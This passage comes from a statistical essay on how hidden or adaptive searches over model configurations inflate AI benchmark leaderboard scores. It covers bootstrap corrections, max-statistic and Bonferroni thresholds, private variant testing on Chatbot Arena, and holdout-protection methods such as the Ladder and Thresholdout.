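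Step 3 measures how much luck raised the leading entry's score in each draw, using that entry's score on all 500 tasks as its true score. Each draw includes every entry's results on the same tasks, which preserves the correlation between entries, so there is no need to estimate ρ.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, while the m-out-of-N bootstrap draws m tasks from the N available, with m smaller than N. The published gaps between closely matched entries are partly luck, but an ordinary bootstrap treats them as real and so underestimates the inflation. Smaller draws are noisy enough to outweigh those gaps. Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated leaderboards with known true scores, modelled on SWE-bench Verified. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Correcting it with the ordinary bootstrap left 0.46 points of that error, and correcting it with the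 m-out-of-N bootstrap left 0.21.

On the real leaderboard, two entries shared the lead with 79.2%, and the method lowers both to 78.3%, an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. An increase that small is weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one. It is not necessarily illusory, though, because the estimate is for the leaders in the 2026 snapshot and the earlier leaders' scores were inflated too. The method also estimates how uncertain each entry's rank is, and Xu and colleagues use this to identify a leading group of 13 entries that the benchmark can't reliably separate.

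If all 173 entries had been equally good, the formula for equal configurations would give about 3.5 points at ρ = 0.5. The estimate is much lower because most entries are too far behind for luck to put them first.

Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, to 3.86 on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50. It exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. The adjustment depends on the leader's margin and score as well as the number of items. The retail and telecom parts of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, each have 114 tasks and seven models, but the adjustment lowers the leader's score by 2.2 points in retail and only 0.18 in telecom. The telecom leader is well ahead of its rivals, and its score of 98% leaves little room for noise.

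To check the method on real data, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They chose the leader and calculated the adjustment on one half, then scored that leader on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the difference between the two scores was 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 after it. Half a benchmark produces about 1.4 times as much inflation as a whole one, so the inflation on the full leaderboards is smaller than 2.38 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment reduced the difference from 1.96 points to 0.18. It did much worse on LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks, where the difference fell only from 7.8 points to 3.2.

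The method can also overcorrect. In a simulation of two models ten points apart, the better one almost always won and the true inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the method still subtracted 0.18. The adjustment also depends on how many tasks are drawn, which is a matter of judgement. Drawing 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified instead of 268 would raise the adjustment for first place from 1.1 points to 1.9. (The leaders' 0.9 is the average for first and second place, because they were tied.) Of the six settings Xu and colleagues compared, the one they chose gave the smallest adjustment on all 14 benchmarks.

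These adjustments correct for ranking the public entries, but not for a developer's private choice of which configuration to submit. If a developer ran an agent 20 times and submitted the best run, the leaderboard would contain only that run's results, and redrawing the tasks could not reveal the other 19. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points, as for Devstral-2, that choice alone would add about 2 points to the score, more than twice the adjustment for the leaders. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases their method leaves out, along with the variation from generating new answers.

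A developer who kept the item-by-item results for all 20 configurations could apply the same bootstrap to them. The developer could also repeatedly split the items into one set for selecting a configuration and another for scoring it, as *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends. Outsiders can do neither, because they have only the winning configuration's results.

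## Family-wise correction applied to a declared list of configurations

A developer who has kept the item-by-item results for all 20 configurations can correct for the search much as Worsley and colleagues corrected for smoothing widths. The developer has to fix the list of configurations before scoring any of them. The correction then gives a critical value that the best margin must exceed.

### Carrying the method over

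Each part of the imaging method has a counterpart in a benchmark:

| | Brain imaging | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of data | Volunteer | Item |
| Family | Every voxel at every smoothing width | Every configuration on the list |
| Null hypothesis | The task has no effect anywhere | No configuration truly beats the comparator |
| Statistic | Largest standardised value in any image | Largest standardised margin |

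The procedure for K configurations and N items runs as follows:

1. Write down the K configurations, the comparator's configuration and the scoring rule.
2. Run all the configurations and the comparator on the same N items, and keep the score for each item.
3. For each configuration, subtract the comparator's score from its own, item by item. If answers are simply right or wrong, each difference is +1, 0 or −1. The average difference is the margin.
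4. Divide each margin by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √N. The largest of the K results is the test statistic.
5. Centre the data by subtracting each configuration's margin from all of its item differences. Every configuration now has an average advantage of exactly zero.
6. Draw N items at random, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for all K configurations. Recalculate the K standardised margins from the centred differences and record only the largest.
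7. Repeat step 6 about 10,000 times. The 95th percentile of the recorded maxima is the critical value, and any configuration whose standardised margin exceeds it passes.

Step 5 creates data in which every configuration equals the comparator, although the null hypothesis also allows some to be worse. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, prove that equality is the worst case under a normal model of the noise. A configuration with a lower true score is less likely to produce a large margin by luck, so a critical value that controls the family-wise error rate when all are equal also controls it when some are worse.

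As with Bonferroni, the 5% limit still holds when some configurations really are better, so the developer can make a claim about the particular configuration that passed.

The correction takes far less computing than its imaging counterpart. An imaging researcher has to reanalyse the images for every shuffled dataset, but a model's score on one item does not normally depend on which other items the benchmark contains, so the software can redraw rows from a table of stored scores without calling the model again. Most of the computing goes into running the full list, which takes 10,500 attempts for 20 configurations, one comparator and 500 items.

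If items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, step 6 should redraw whole groups. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) does this on a longevity benchmark, keeping rows from the same participants together. It applies each redraw to every comparison in the same part of the experiment, which is most of what a max-statistic correction needs. But it corrects with Bonferroni instead, in families of 9 to 16 comparisons, and describes its control of the family-wise error rate as approximate. It discloses that one family's main set of comparisons changed twice after the pilot results were visible, though before the final plan was frozen, so that set was fixed with some knowledge of the results.

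### A four-point margin on 500 items

Suppose the best of 20 configurations scores 74% on 500 items and the comparator scores 70%. The two differ on 60 items, or 12% of the benchmark. The new model alone is right on 40 of these, and the comparator alone is right on 20. The standardised margin is

z = 0.04 / √((0.12 − 0.04²) / 500) = 2.60

The critical value depends on how closely the 20 margins move together. If every pair of margins has the same correlation r, Yang and Chen's formula gives the chance that the largest exceeds a value c when no configuration is better:

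P(largest > c) = average over H of 1 − Φ((c − √r × H) / √(1 − r))^20

Here H is the luck that all the margins share, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Once H is known, the remaining luck is independent across margins, so the chance that all 20 stay below c is the chance that one does, raised to the 20th power. The critical values below are the values of c at which the overall chance that at least one margin reaches c is 0.05.

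| Correction | Critical value | Corrected p-value | Does z = 2.60 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Max-statistic, r = 0.8 | 2.36 | 0.028 | Yes |
| Max-statistic, r = 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.056 | No |
| Bonferroni | 2.81 | 0.093 | No |

Whether the margin passes depends on the correlation, and the result changes at r of about 0.57. If a developer reports only the winning score, the comparator's score and the number of configurations, readers cannot tell whether the margin passes.

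### Where the correlation comes from

Even if the configurations' scores were independent of one another and of the comparator's, any two of their margins would have a correlation of 0.5. Each margin subtracts the same comparator score, so a comparator score that is low by chance raises all 20 margins.

For right-or-wrong items, a developer can estimate the correlation by counting disagreements. Let D be the share of items on which two configurations get different results, and C the share on which a configuration and the comparator do. If the configurations are about equally accurate, then

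r ≈ 1 − D / (2C)

In the example, C is 12%. The correlation is 0.8 if two configurations typically differ on 24 of the 500 items, and 0.5 if they differ on 60. The four-point margin passes if they differ on fewer than about 52 items. Configurations with small differences in prompt wording might well stay below that number, but those with different scaffolds might not. Randomness in the model's answers also adds disagreements, so running each configuration once gives a lower correlation than averaging several runs.

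The resampling procedure needs no estimate of r. A developer who uses the formula instead has to set r to the lowest correlation between any two configurations, because the average can hide one unusual configuration that gives the search an extra chance of a lucky score.

The correlation must also be calculated for the published score. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 general-knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematics problems. The typical correlation between two variants was 0.89 when all the questions were pooled, but only 0.46 for a plain average of the two benchmark results, which is the published type of score. GSM8K has 9% of the questions but contributes about 91% of the noise in that average, and the variants disagreed more on mathematics. When resampling, the developer should therefore redraw questions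 separately within each benchmark and recalculate the published average each time.

Even that figure depends on what the researcher treats as random. When Yang and Chen redrew MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks instead of single questions, the correlation for the average rose from 0.46 to 0.92. Some subjects suit all five variants, and a different choice of subjects would raise or lower their scores together.

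### What a pass supports

If the margins in the example have a correlation of 0.8, the developer can claim that the winning configuration has a higher true score than the comparator. The procedure limits the chance of a false claim of this kind to 5%, whichever configuration the developer publishes. That 5% is an average over all the ways the search could have turned out, and Yang and Chen point out that it is not guaranteed to hold among the cases in which this configuration won.

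The published 74% is still subject to the winner's curse after passing the test. If the configurations are equally good, the expected excess in the margin, calculated with the inflation formula from the previous section, is 1.3 points with r = 0.8 and 2.0 points with r = 0.5.

The same critical value gives a lower limit on each configuration's true margin. The developer subtracts the critical value times the standard error from the observed margin. The 20 resulting limits are simultaneous confidence bounds, meaning that there is at most a 5% chance that any of them is above its configuration's true margin. If all 20 limits are correct, the winner's limit is correct too, so the 5% bound still holds when the developer chooses the winner after seeing the scores.

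In the example the standard error is 1.54 points. The lower limits on the advantage are:

| Correction | Lower limit on the winner's advantage (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| Max-statistic, r = 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Max-statistic, r = 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Bonferroni | −0.3 |

After a search of 20 configurations, the data can support the claim "at least 0.4 points better", which is much less impressive than "four points better".

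A developer can put a lower limit on the score itself by leaving out the comparator and resampling the 20 scores. If two configurations typically differ on 24 items, the limit for the 74% winner is about 69.6%. This is below the comparator's 70%, even though the winner's margin passed the test, because a single score includes all the data noise, most of which cancels out in a paired comparison.

Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, developed limits of this kind for choosing among machine-learning models. Their method combines a max-statistic correction with a bootstrap that reweights the test cases to simulate lower true accuracies. The limit is the accuracy at which the observed result would be just unlikely enough to reject that accuracy.

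In one example, they trained 100 versions of a classifier that detects malignant breast tissue and tested the 12 most promising on the same 175 held-out cases. The best version classified 96.0% of the cases correctly, and their method put the lower limit on its accuracy at 92.0%. The standard Wilson interval gave a lower limit of 90.1% with the Šidák correction, which is almost the same as Bonferroni and ignores the overlap between models. If they had picked one model before looking at the 175 cases, the Wilson limit would have been 92.8%. Accounting for the overlap thus recovered 1.9 of the 2.7 percentage points by which the Šidák correction lowered the limit.

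In simulations with 50 to 150 test cases, these limits held at least as often as intended in most settings and were sometimes slightly too cautious. But Rink and Brannath note that the winner's estimated accuracy is still too optimistic, so a developer should publish the limit beside the score.

### Comparators with several runs

The procedure assumes one comparator run, chosen without regard to its score. If the comparator's developer published its best run, luck probably raised its score and shrank the margin. A claim that still passes is generally safe, but a real advantage may fail the test. Yang and Chen checked this on 12 families of models from a public leaderboard, choosing the strongest rival afresh in every redraw. Large margins were at least 300 times rarer than their formula predicts for a fixed comparator. Choosing the strongest rival can only reduce the margin, but it can also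 change the margin's standard error, so this result from one leaderboard does not prove that the claim holds in general.

If the developer makes the opposite choice, running the rival five times and using the lowest score, a correction for 20 configurations is too lenient. The reported margin is then the largest of 100, because each of the 20 configurations can be paired with any of the five rival runs. A Bonferroni correction for 100 pairings requires a margin of 3.29 standard errors. Averaging the rival's five results on each item is simpler, and it removes the choice of run and some of the noise.

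A related problem arises when the results decide which system counts as the "new" one. If researchers compare two equally good models and treat the higher scorer as the new one, either model can produce a false positive, so a one-sided test at 5% has a false positive rate of 10%.

Developers who copy a rival's score from a launch report usually lack the rival's item-level results, so they cannot calculate paired differences. Treating the two scores in the example as independent gives a standard error of 2.84 points. The four-point margin is then 1.41 standard errors, which would not be significant even without a correction for the search. Publishing item-level results would therefore help competitors make sound comparisons and let outsiders check the developer's own.

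### Small benchmarks

The critical values in the example rely on the averages of item scores following a bell curve, an approximation that is reasonable for 500 items but can fail badly on smaller benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations with known true accuracies and found that standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. If a model gets every item right, the standard interval has zero width. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and in paired comparisons of two models on few items, both methods covered the true value much less than 95% of the time.

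A correction for 20 tests depends on rare outcomes, which small samples represent poorly. If the new model alone solves four items on a 30-item benchmark and the comparator alone solves none, the bell-curve approximation gives z = 2.15 and a p-value of 0.016. An exact test instead uses the probability that four fair coin tosses would all favour the new model, which is one in 16, or 0.063, so no result with only four disagreements can reach the 5% level. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 20 configurations, the new model would have to win at least nine items even if it lost none, a margin of 30 percentage points.

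In the 500-item example, the exact p-value is 0.0067 and the bell-curve calculation gives 0.0047. The difference does not change any of the verdicts.

Resampling doesn't solve the small-sample problem, because it can only redraw the few disagreements that occurred. In the 30-item example, 1.4% of redraws would contain none of the four disagreements, so the margin would have no spread to be divided by. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared many methods in simulations of benchmarks with up to 100 items. On paired right-or-wrong data, none of the bootstrap intervals reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

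For simultaneous intervals on benchmarks of 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction with intervals designed for small samples. With 20 configurations, the Šidák critical value would be 2.80 on the bell-curve scale, almost identical to Bonferroni's 2.81. On a small benchmark, the developer can therefore lose the main benefit of the imaging method, a lower threshold when configurations overlap.

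For p-values, Arawjo recommends Romano and Wolf's resampling method, but only with at least 30 items. It works like the max-statistic procedure, except that after the best configurations pass, it removes them from the list and recalculates the critical value for the rest. This makes it easier for other configurations to pass but does not change the result for the winner.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons. In Arawjo's later simulations, Bonett and Price's simple adjusted interval ran much faster than a Bayesian paired method and was more reliable in the worst cases. Either would be a better starting point than the standard interval, but the developer would still have to correct it for the search.

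### The case against adjusting

A developer who ran 20 configurations and claims that configuration 7 beats the rival might object that the other 19 don't matter, because the claim concerns only configuration 7. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections*, defends the general principle behind this objection, calling it a fallacy to use family-based error rates for conclusions about individual hypotheses.

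The objection is right about a configuration named in advance. If the developer commits to configuration 7 before scoring, its chance of a false positive is 5%, and running the other 19 does not change that. But here the developer names configuration 7 because it scored highest. Suppose all 20 configurations are exactly as good as the comparator. Each has a 5% chance of exceeding the uncorrected threshold of 1.64, but the chance that the highest exceeds it is 19% if the margins have a correlation of 0.8, and 34% if the correlation is 0.5. These are the error rates for the published claim, because it is always about the highest.

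Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2022) apply the same reasoning in PIMA, which likewise requires researchers to specify every analysis in advance.

Critics have also argued that corrections address the wrong question. In 1998 Perneger compared getting a corrected result to ordering 20 laboratory tests for a patient and learning only that some were abnormal. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that this describes a single combined test. Bonferroni and many similar methods give a result for each hypothesis, as the max-statistic procedure does for each configuration.

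Choosing the family is harder. Perneger, Rubin and others argue that the choice is arbitrary, since the same reasoning could require researchers to correct for every test in their careers. Frane accepts that the choice is partly subjective but compares it to choosing a sample size, which also takes judgement. A developer who tries 20 configurations on each of ten benchmarks and makes a separate claim about each benchmark could reasonably treat them as ten families of 20. If the developer advertises only the most favourable benchmark, the family has 200 members, and the Bonferroni threshold rises to 3.48 standard errors.

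Corrections also make real improvements harder to detect. Frane proposes collecting a larger sample. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given advantage in one particular configuration, a developer with 20 configurations would need about 66% more items with the max-statistic correction at r = 0.8, or 115% more with Bonferroni. An established benchmark has a fixed number of items, so adding more may be impossible, but the developer can shorten the list of configurations instead. The four-point margin in the example would be significant even with Bonferroni if the list had ten or fewer configurations.

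Another option is to name one primary configuration before scoring and test only that one, at the ordinary threshold of 1.64. The developer can still publish the other 19 results as description. Frane doubts that any competent statistician would correct a primary test for descriptive follow-ups. However, the developer could not then switch the headline claim to another configuration that scored higher. Planning all 20 tests in advance doesn't remove the need for a correction. Many textbooks exempt planned tests, but Frane finds no scientific basis for the exemption.

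Readers can check a reported correction, or apply the one they prefer, only if every comparison is published. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports about 30 comparisons without a family-wise correction and leaves the adjustment to readers. It notes that Holm's method, a stepwise version of Bonferroni, would leave three of its five main comparisons significant. If a researcher has planned no specific tests, the number of results that could have become the headline may be unknowable. Frane warns that correcting only for the tests that were run then gives a false sense of security.

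## Searches that are hidden or guided by earlier scores

The max-statistic correction works for a developer who writes down 20 configurations, runs them all and keeps the results. Published AI scores rarely come with such a list, and often no fixed list existed, because developers tend to look at each result before deciding what to try next.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented hidden search took place on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, on a scale like that of chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

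Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected random Arena votes from January to March 2025 and worked out which companies had made the anonymous models. They found 27 private variants from Meta, tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Counting Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks brings Meta's total to 43. The variants were different versions of the model, not different prompts for one model. Arena published scores only for models that became public.

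Singh and colleagues could not see those scores either, so they could not tell whether Meta released the variant that scored highest. Meta's public entry did differ from its standard model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and promised to add the downloadable version separately.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names to see how much a private tester could gain from luck. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. That is true, but picking the best of several scores takes advantage of such noise. The intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of roughly 11. With 27 equally good variants, the highest score would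 be about 22 points too high on average.

The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer testing many variants, but they report the result inconsistently. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while their main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. A technical note on the dispute, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with luck, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. Arena's own simulation, which used identical models, gave an inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points under the inflation formula for equally good configurations. The identical copies had wider intervals,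 probably because they had collected fewer votes.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. Arena was defending its own product. It denied favouritism, saying that its policy, public since March 2024, let any developer test as many variants as capacity allowed.

Arena has one advantage over a fixed benchmark because it keeps collecting votes after the developer has picked a variant. These new votes did not influence the choice, so they dilute the lucky votes that did. Once a model has as many new votes as private ones, about half of the inflation is gone. On a benchmark with 500 fixed items, the inflation from luck in the winning score is permanent.

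Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena labels the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers may still test several variants, and Arena still shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every private result and a limit on the number of variants tested at a time, such as three.

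### How many hidden attempts a margin can survive

An outsider who doesn't know the number of attempts can't calculate the right correction. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden attempts there could have been with the published margin still significant after correction. They took the idea from Robert Rosenthal's 1979 "file-drawer number", which serves a similar purpose for unpublished studies.

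Their model divides the luck in each score into three parts. All models share some of it, because they answer the same items. Variants from one developer share some more, because they have similar strengths and weaknesses. The rest belongs to each variant alone. Subtracting the comparator's score cancels the luck that all models share. If two variants' scores have correlation ρ_w, and a variant's score and the comparator's have correlation ρ_b, then the correlation between two margins is

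r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2(1 − ρ_b))

With this r, the formula for the largest of K margins gives a p-value for any number of attempts. The analyst raises K until the p-value passes 0.05. Take the four-point margin on 500 items from the previous section, which is 2.60 standard errors:

| Assumed correlation between margins (r) | Most attempts the margin can survive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
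| 0.8 | about 83 |
| 1 | no limit |

The last row has no limit because identical variants amount to a single test. The method gives a curve instead of a single conclusion because r depends on variants that outsiders have never seen. An independent assessor inside the lab could measure r.

Yang and Chen apply the model to 27 hidden variants, the number documented for Meta, with ρ_b set at 0.5. For each assumed correlation, they calculate how many independent attempts would require the same margin:

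| Correlation between variants (ρ_w) | Margin needed (standard errors) | Equivalent number of independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

In these scenarios, 27 related variants are therefore equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. The correlations are in the range that Yang and Chen measured in public models and in variants they trained themselves, but they present these values as illustrations because a private family could be different. The typical correlation varied greatly with the training method alone. It was between 0.42 and 0.58 among the variants they trained by ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and 0.81 with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

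The analyst also has to measure the correlation on the score that the leaderboard ranks, as the five Qwen variants in the previous section showed. Their pooled correlation was about 0.90, but the correlation for their average benchmark score was 0.46. With 27 variants, the first figure requires a margin of 2.2 standard errors and the second about 2.7, so an analyst who used the pooled figure would wrongly accept a margin of 2.5. On Arena, each variant collects its own votes, and Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between scores from the same developer. Each variant tested privately there is therefore a nearly independent chance to get a high score by luck.

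They then checked the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average on six benchmarks. In 391 of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models from different developers, the lead was not significant even without correcting for hidden attempts. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbours on a crowded leaderboard are bound to be close, so the ranking as a whole can still be meaningful. But ordinary noise is already enough to explain most one-place leads, so hidden selection can change the conclusion about only a few.

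The top model's lead was one of those few, at 2.61 standard errors. If its hidden variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead could remain significant after correction for up to 17 attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the standard error and in the correlation with the comparator lowers that limit to 8. For the lead to remain significant after correction for 27 attempts, the correlation between variants would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 with the same allowance. Developers' public records suggest how common such searches might be. Of 1,663 organisations that submitted models to the leaderboard, 68% submitted at least two and 3.2% at least 27, but nobody knows how many more they tested privately.

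A lead that passes this test shows that at least one of the developer's variants beats the comparator, but not necessarily the one it submitted. The method requires the developer to have fixed the whole family of variants before seeing any benchmark scores. Yang and Chen exclude searches in which scores guided the next variant, and they had no records showing whether any developer on the leaderboard had fixed its variants in advance.

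### Why feedback multiplies the possibilities

Suppose a developer starts with one prompt and tries 20 small changes to it, one at a time. None of the changes makes a difference in general, but each happens to help or hurt on a few of the benchmark's 500 items. About half of the changes raise the score. The developer combines those changes in a final prompt and tests it on the same items.

If the effects are additive, the final prompt includes ten lucky gains. If s is the standard deviation of a single change's effect on the score, the best single change raises the score by 1.87s on average, and the combined prompt raises it by about 8s.

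The developer has now tried 21 prompts besides the original, so a Bonferroni correction requires a margin of 2.82 standard errors. If the 20 effects are independent and equally variable, the combined prompt passes that threshold about 30% of the time, even though it is no better than the original. The correction was supposed to limit this to 5%.

It fails because the earlier results determined the final prompt. Each change could have been kept or dropped, so the developer could have ended up with any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 prompts. All of them belong in the family, because the developer would have reported each one under some set of results. A Bonferroni correction for a million prompts requires a margin of about 5.3 standard errors, or eight points in the four-point example, which few real improvements could reach.

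This example uses only one fact from each test, whether the score went up. Using exact scores allows many more paths. A benchmark with 500 right-or-wrong items has 501 possible scores, so 19 rounds can produce about 10⁵¹ different histories, and each could lead to a different twentieth configuration. In practice, most of those histories would lead to much the same prompt, so the count is a worst case, but a correction meant to hold for any developer has to allow for it. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this kind of search with one in which the experimenter designs every model before testing any of them, and has little to worry about if the test set is large.

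Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how far feedback alone can take someone. On a test with yes-or-no answers, a participant submits many sets of random answers and keeps every set that scores above 50%. The final submission answers each item by majority vote among the sets that were kept. Its true accuracy is still 50%, because the participant knows nothing about the subject. For a test with 500 items, the expected scores work out as follows:

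| Random submissions | Highest single score | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 60% |
| 400 | 56.6% | 69% |

The attack is hardly better than picking the highest score after 20 submissions, but it is far better after 400. Its inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the inflation from picking the highest score in a fixed list grows much more slowly. A developer who only edits prompts has much less control over individual answers than this participant, so the table gives an idea of what is possible rather than typical.

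### Limiting what each score reveals

An organiser who keeps the items private can prevent most of this by giving less feedback. Blum and Hardt designed a method for machine-learning competitions, which they call the Ladder:

1. Keep a record of the participant's best published score.
2. Score each new submission on the private items.
3. If it beats the recorded score by more than a set step, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
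4. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

The participant learns nothing from small changes in score, which the majority-vote attack relies on. The method also greatly reduces the number of possible histories. With a step of five percentage points, the published score can rise only about 20 times, so a list of those rises describes the entire history. For 10,000 submissions on 500 items, exact scores allow about 10^27,000 histories, while Blum and Hardt's counting argument limits the Ladder to about 10^130. They apply a Bonferroni-style bound to every submission that could appear in any of those histories, so the bound holds whatever strategy the participant uses.

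That guarantee is useful only for very large test sets. For 20 submissions on 500 items, their formula allows an error of nearly 40 percentage points even with the best choice of step. The Ladder performs much better than this in tests. When Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack against a leaderboard with 4,000 private answers, ordinary scores became badly inflated, but the Ladder's scores were inflated about as much as they would be for a fixed list of random submissions.

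Those tests used a version of the Ladder that automatically sets the step at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. This is lenient, roughly a significance level of 0.15, and Blum and Hardt do not correct it for repeated use, so a new best score on the Ladder is not proof of a real improvement. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle machine-learning competition through the Ladder. The ranking was almost the same as on the ordinary leaderboard, but the contest had little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent.

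Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different restriction, the reusable holdout, in 2015. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) analyses its algorithm, Thresholdout. The developer works freely with one set of items, while a server keeps a second set hidden. For each configuration, the server compares the scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the score on the developer's own items, which the developer already knew. If they disagree, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance of such answers.

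Suppose a configuration scores 74% on the developer's items and 73% on the hidden ones. The server returns 74%, and the developer learns only that the result holds up on the hidden items. If the hidden score is 68%, the server returns 68% plus a little random noise, which suggests that the configuration was tuned too closely to the visible items. The noise limits how much any single hidden item can influence an answer, a property known as differential privacy, so the developer can't gradually learn the quirks of the hidden set.

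A developer can check a great many configurations this way if most of them hold up. The method can handle only a limited number that don't, and according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), that limit grows only with the square of the number of hidden items.

Both methods work only if an organiser controls the items. ARC Prize, which keeps some of its games unpublished, could use either. They can't help with a public benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, which developers can run on their own computers as often as they like.

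### What happened on Kaggle

For years, entrants in machine-learning contests reused the same test data thousands of times, and this seems to have done little damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle randomly splits each test set in two. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their scores should have dropped on the private part.

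Across 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores matched closely, and among the best submissions they typically differed by less than one percentage point. The best submissions' scores differed more often than a simple model of chance predicted, so there may have been some overfitting, but on large test sets even a tiny difference is statistically detectable. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says the finding astonished its authors, and notes that the ranking of models on ImageNet, a heavily used image benchmark, also held up on newly collected pictures.

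Blum and Hardt had already suggested a reason. Someone who checks a test score only to see whether the latest model is clearly better than the last one is unknowingly following the Ladder's rule.

Two relevant differences between AI benchmarks and those contests are size and access to the answers. In the four largest accuracy competitions, the public part had between 3,171 and 530,455 examples, and participants never saw the answers. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, and their answers are published. Among the few Kaggle competitions where public and private scores diverged substantially, one had a public part of 90 examples, and another drew all its data from seven people.

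More recent evidence on tuning is mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analyses automated searches for the best training settings of conventional models, such as linear ones. In about 60% of the searches, the final choice did at least as well on new data as every earlier front-runner. In the rest, some of the later tuning made performance on new data worse.

Singh and colleagues studied a related risk for language models, which is that private testing gives developers training material as well as scores. Running three private variants instead of one raised the share of Arena's prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts in Arena's style, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, with little benefit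 on other tasks. Arena objected that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The experiment also measures the effect of training on similar prompts, which can teach a model something useful about them, so it doesn't show how much developers overfit by scoring the same items repeatedly.

### A threshold that doesn't need the number of attempts

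In *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking*, the economists McCloskey and Michaillat (2026) propose a way to set a significance threshold without knowing how many attempts a researcher made. P-hacking means trying different data or analyses until a result is significant. Correcting for a known number of attempts doesn't solve the problem, because a researcher who faces a stricter threshold may make more attempts. Their threshold is meant to still work after researchers have adjusted to it.

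An earlier version, *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (2020), sets out the model in detail. A researcher collects a sample and tests it. If the result is not significant, the researcher repeats the process with another sample. Each attempt has a probability γ of being finished before something ends the project, such as a loss of funding or a rival's publication. Because significant results bring larger rewards, the best strategy is to continue until one appears.

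Let p be the chance that a single test passes by luck. The researcher makes 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)) attempts on average, so the chance of eventually reporting a false positive is p times that number. Setting this equal to the target α and solving for p gives

p = α(1 − γ) / (1 − αγ)

This is a Bonferroni correction for the average number of attempts, which the model predicts from γ. McCloskey and Michaillat estimated γ from records of how many studies in medicine and the social sciences are completed and published. Their rule of thumb is to test at one fifth of the usual significance level, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.8 and raises the one-sided threshold from 1.64 to 2.31 standard errors.

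An AI developer can run a new configuration in hours, with little danger that the project will end first, so γ should be much higher. The formula then gives stricter thresholds:

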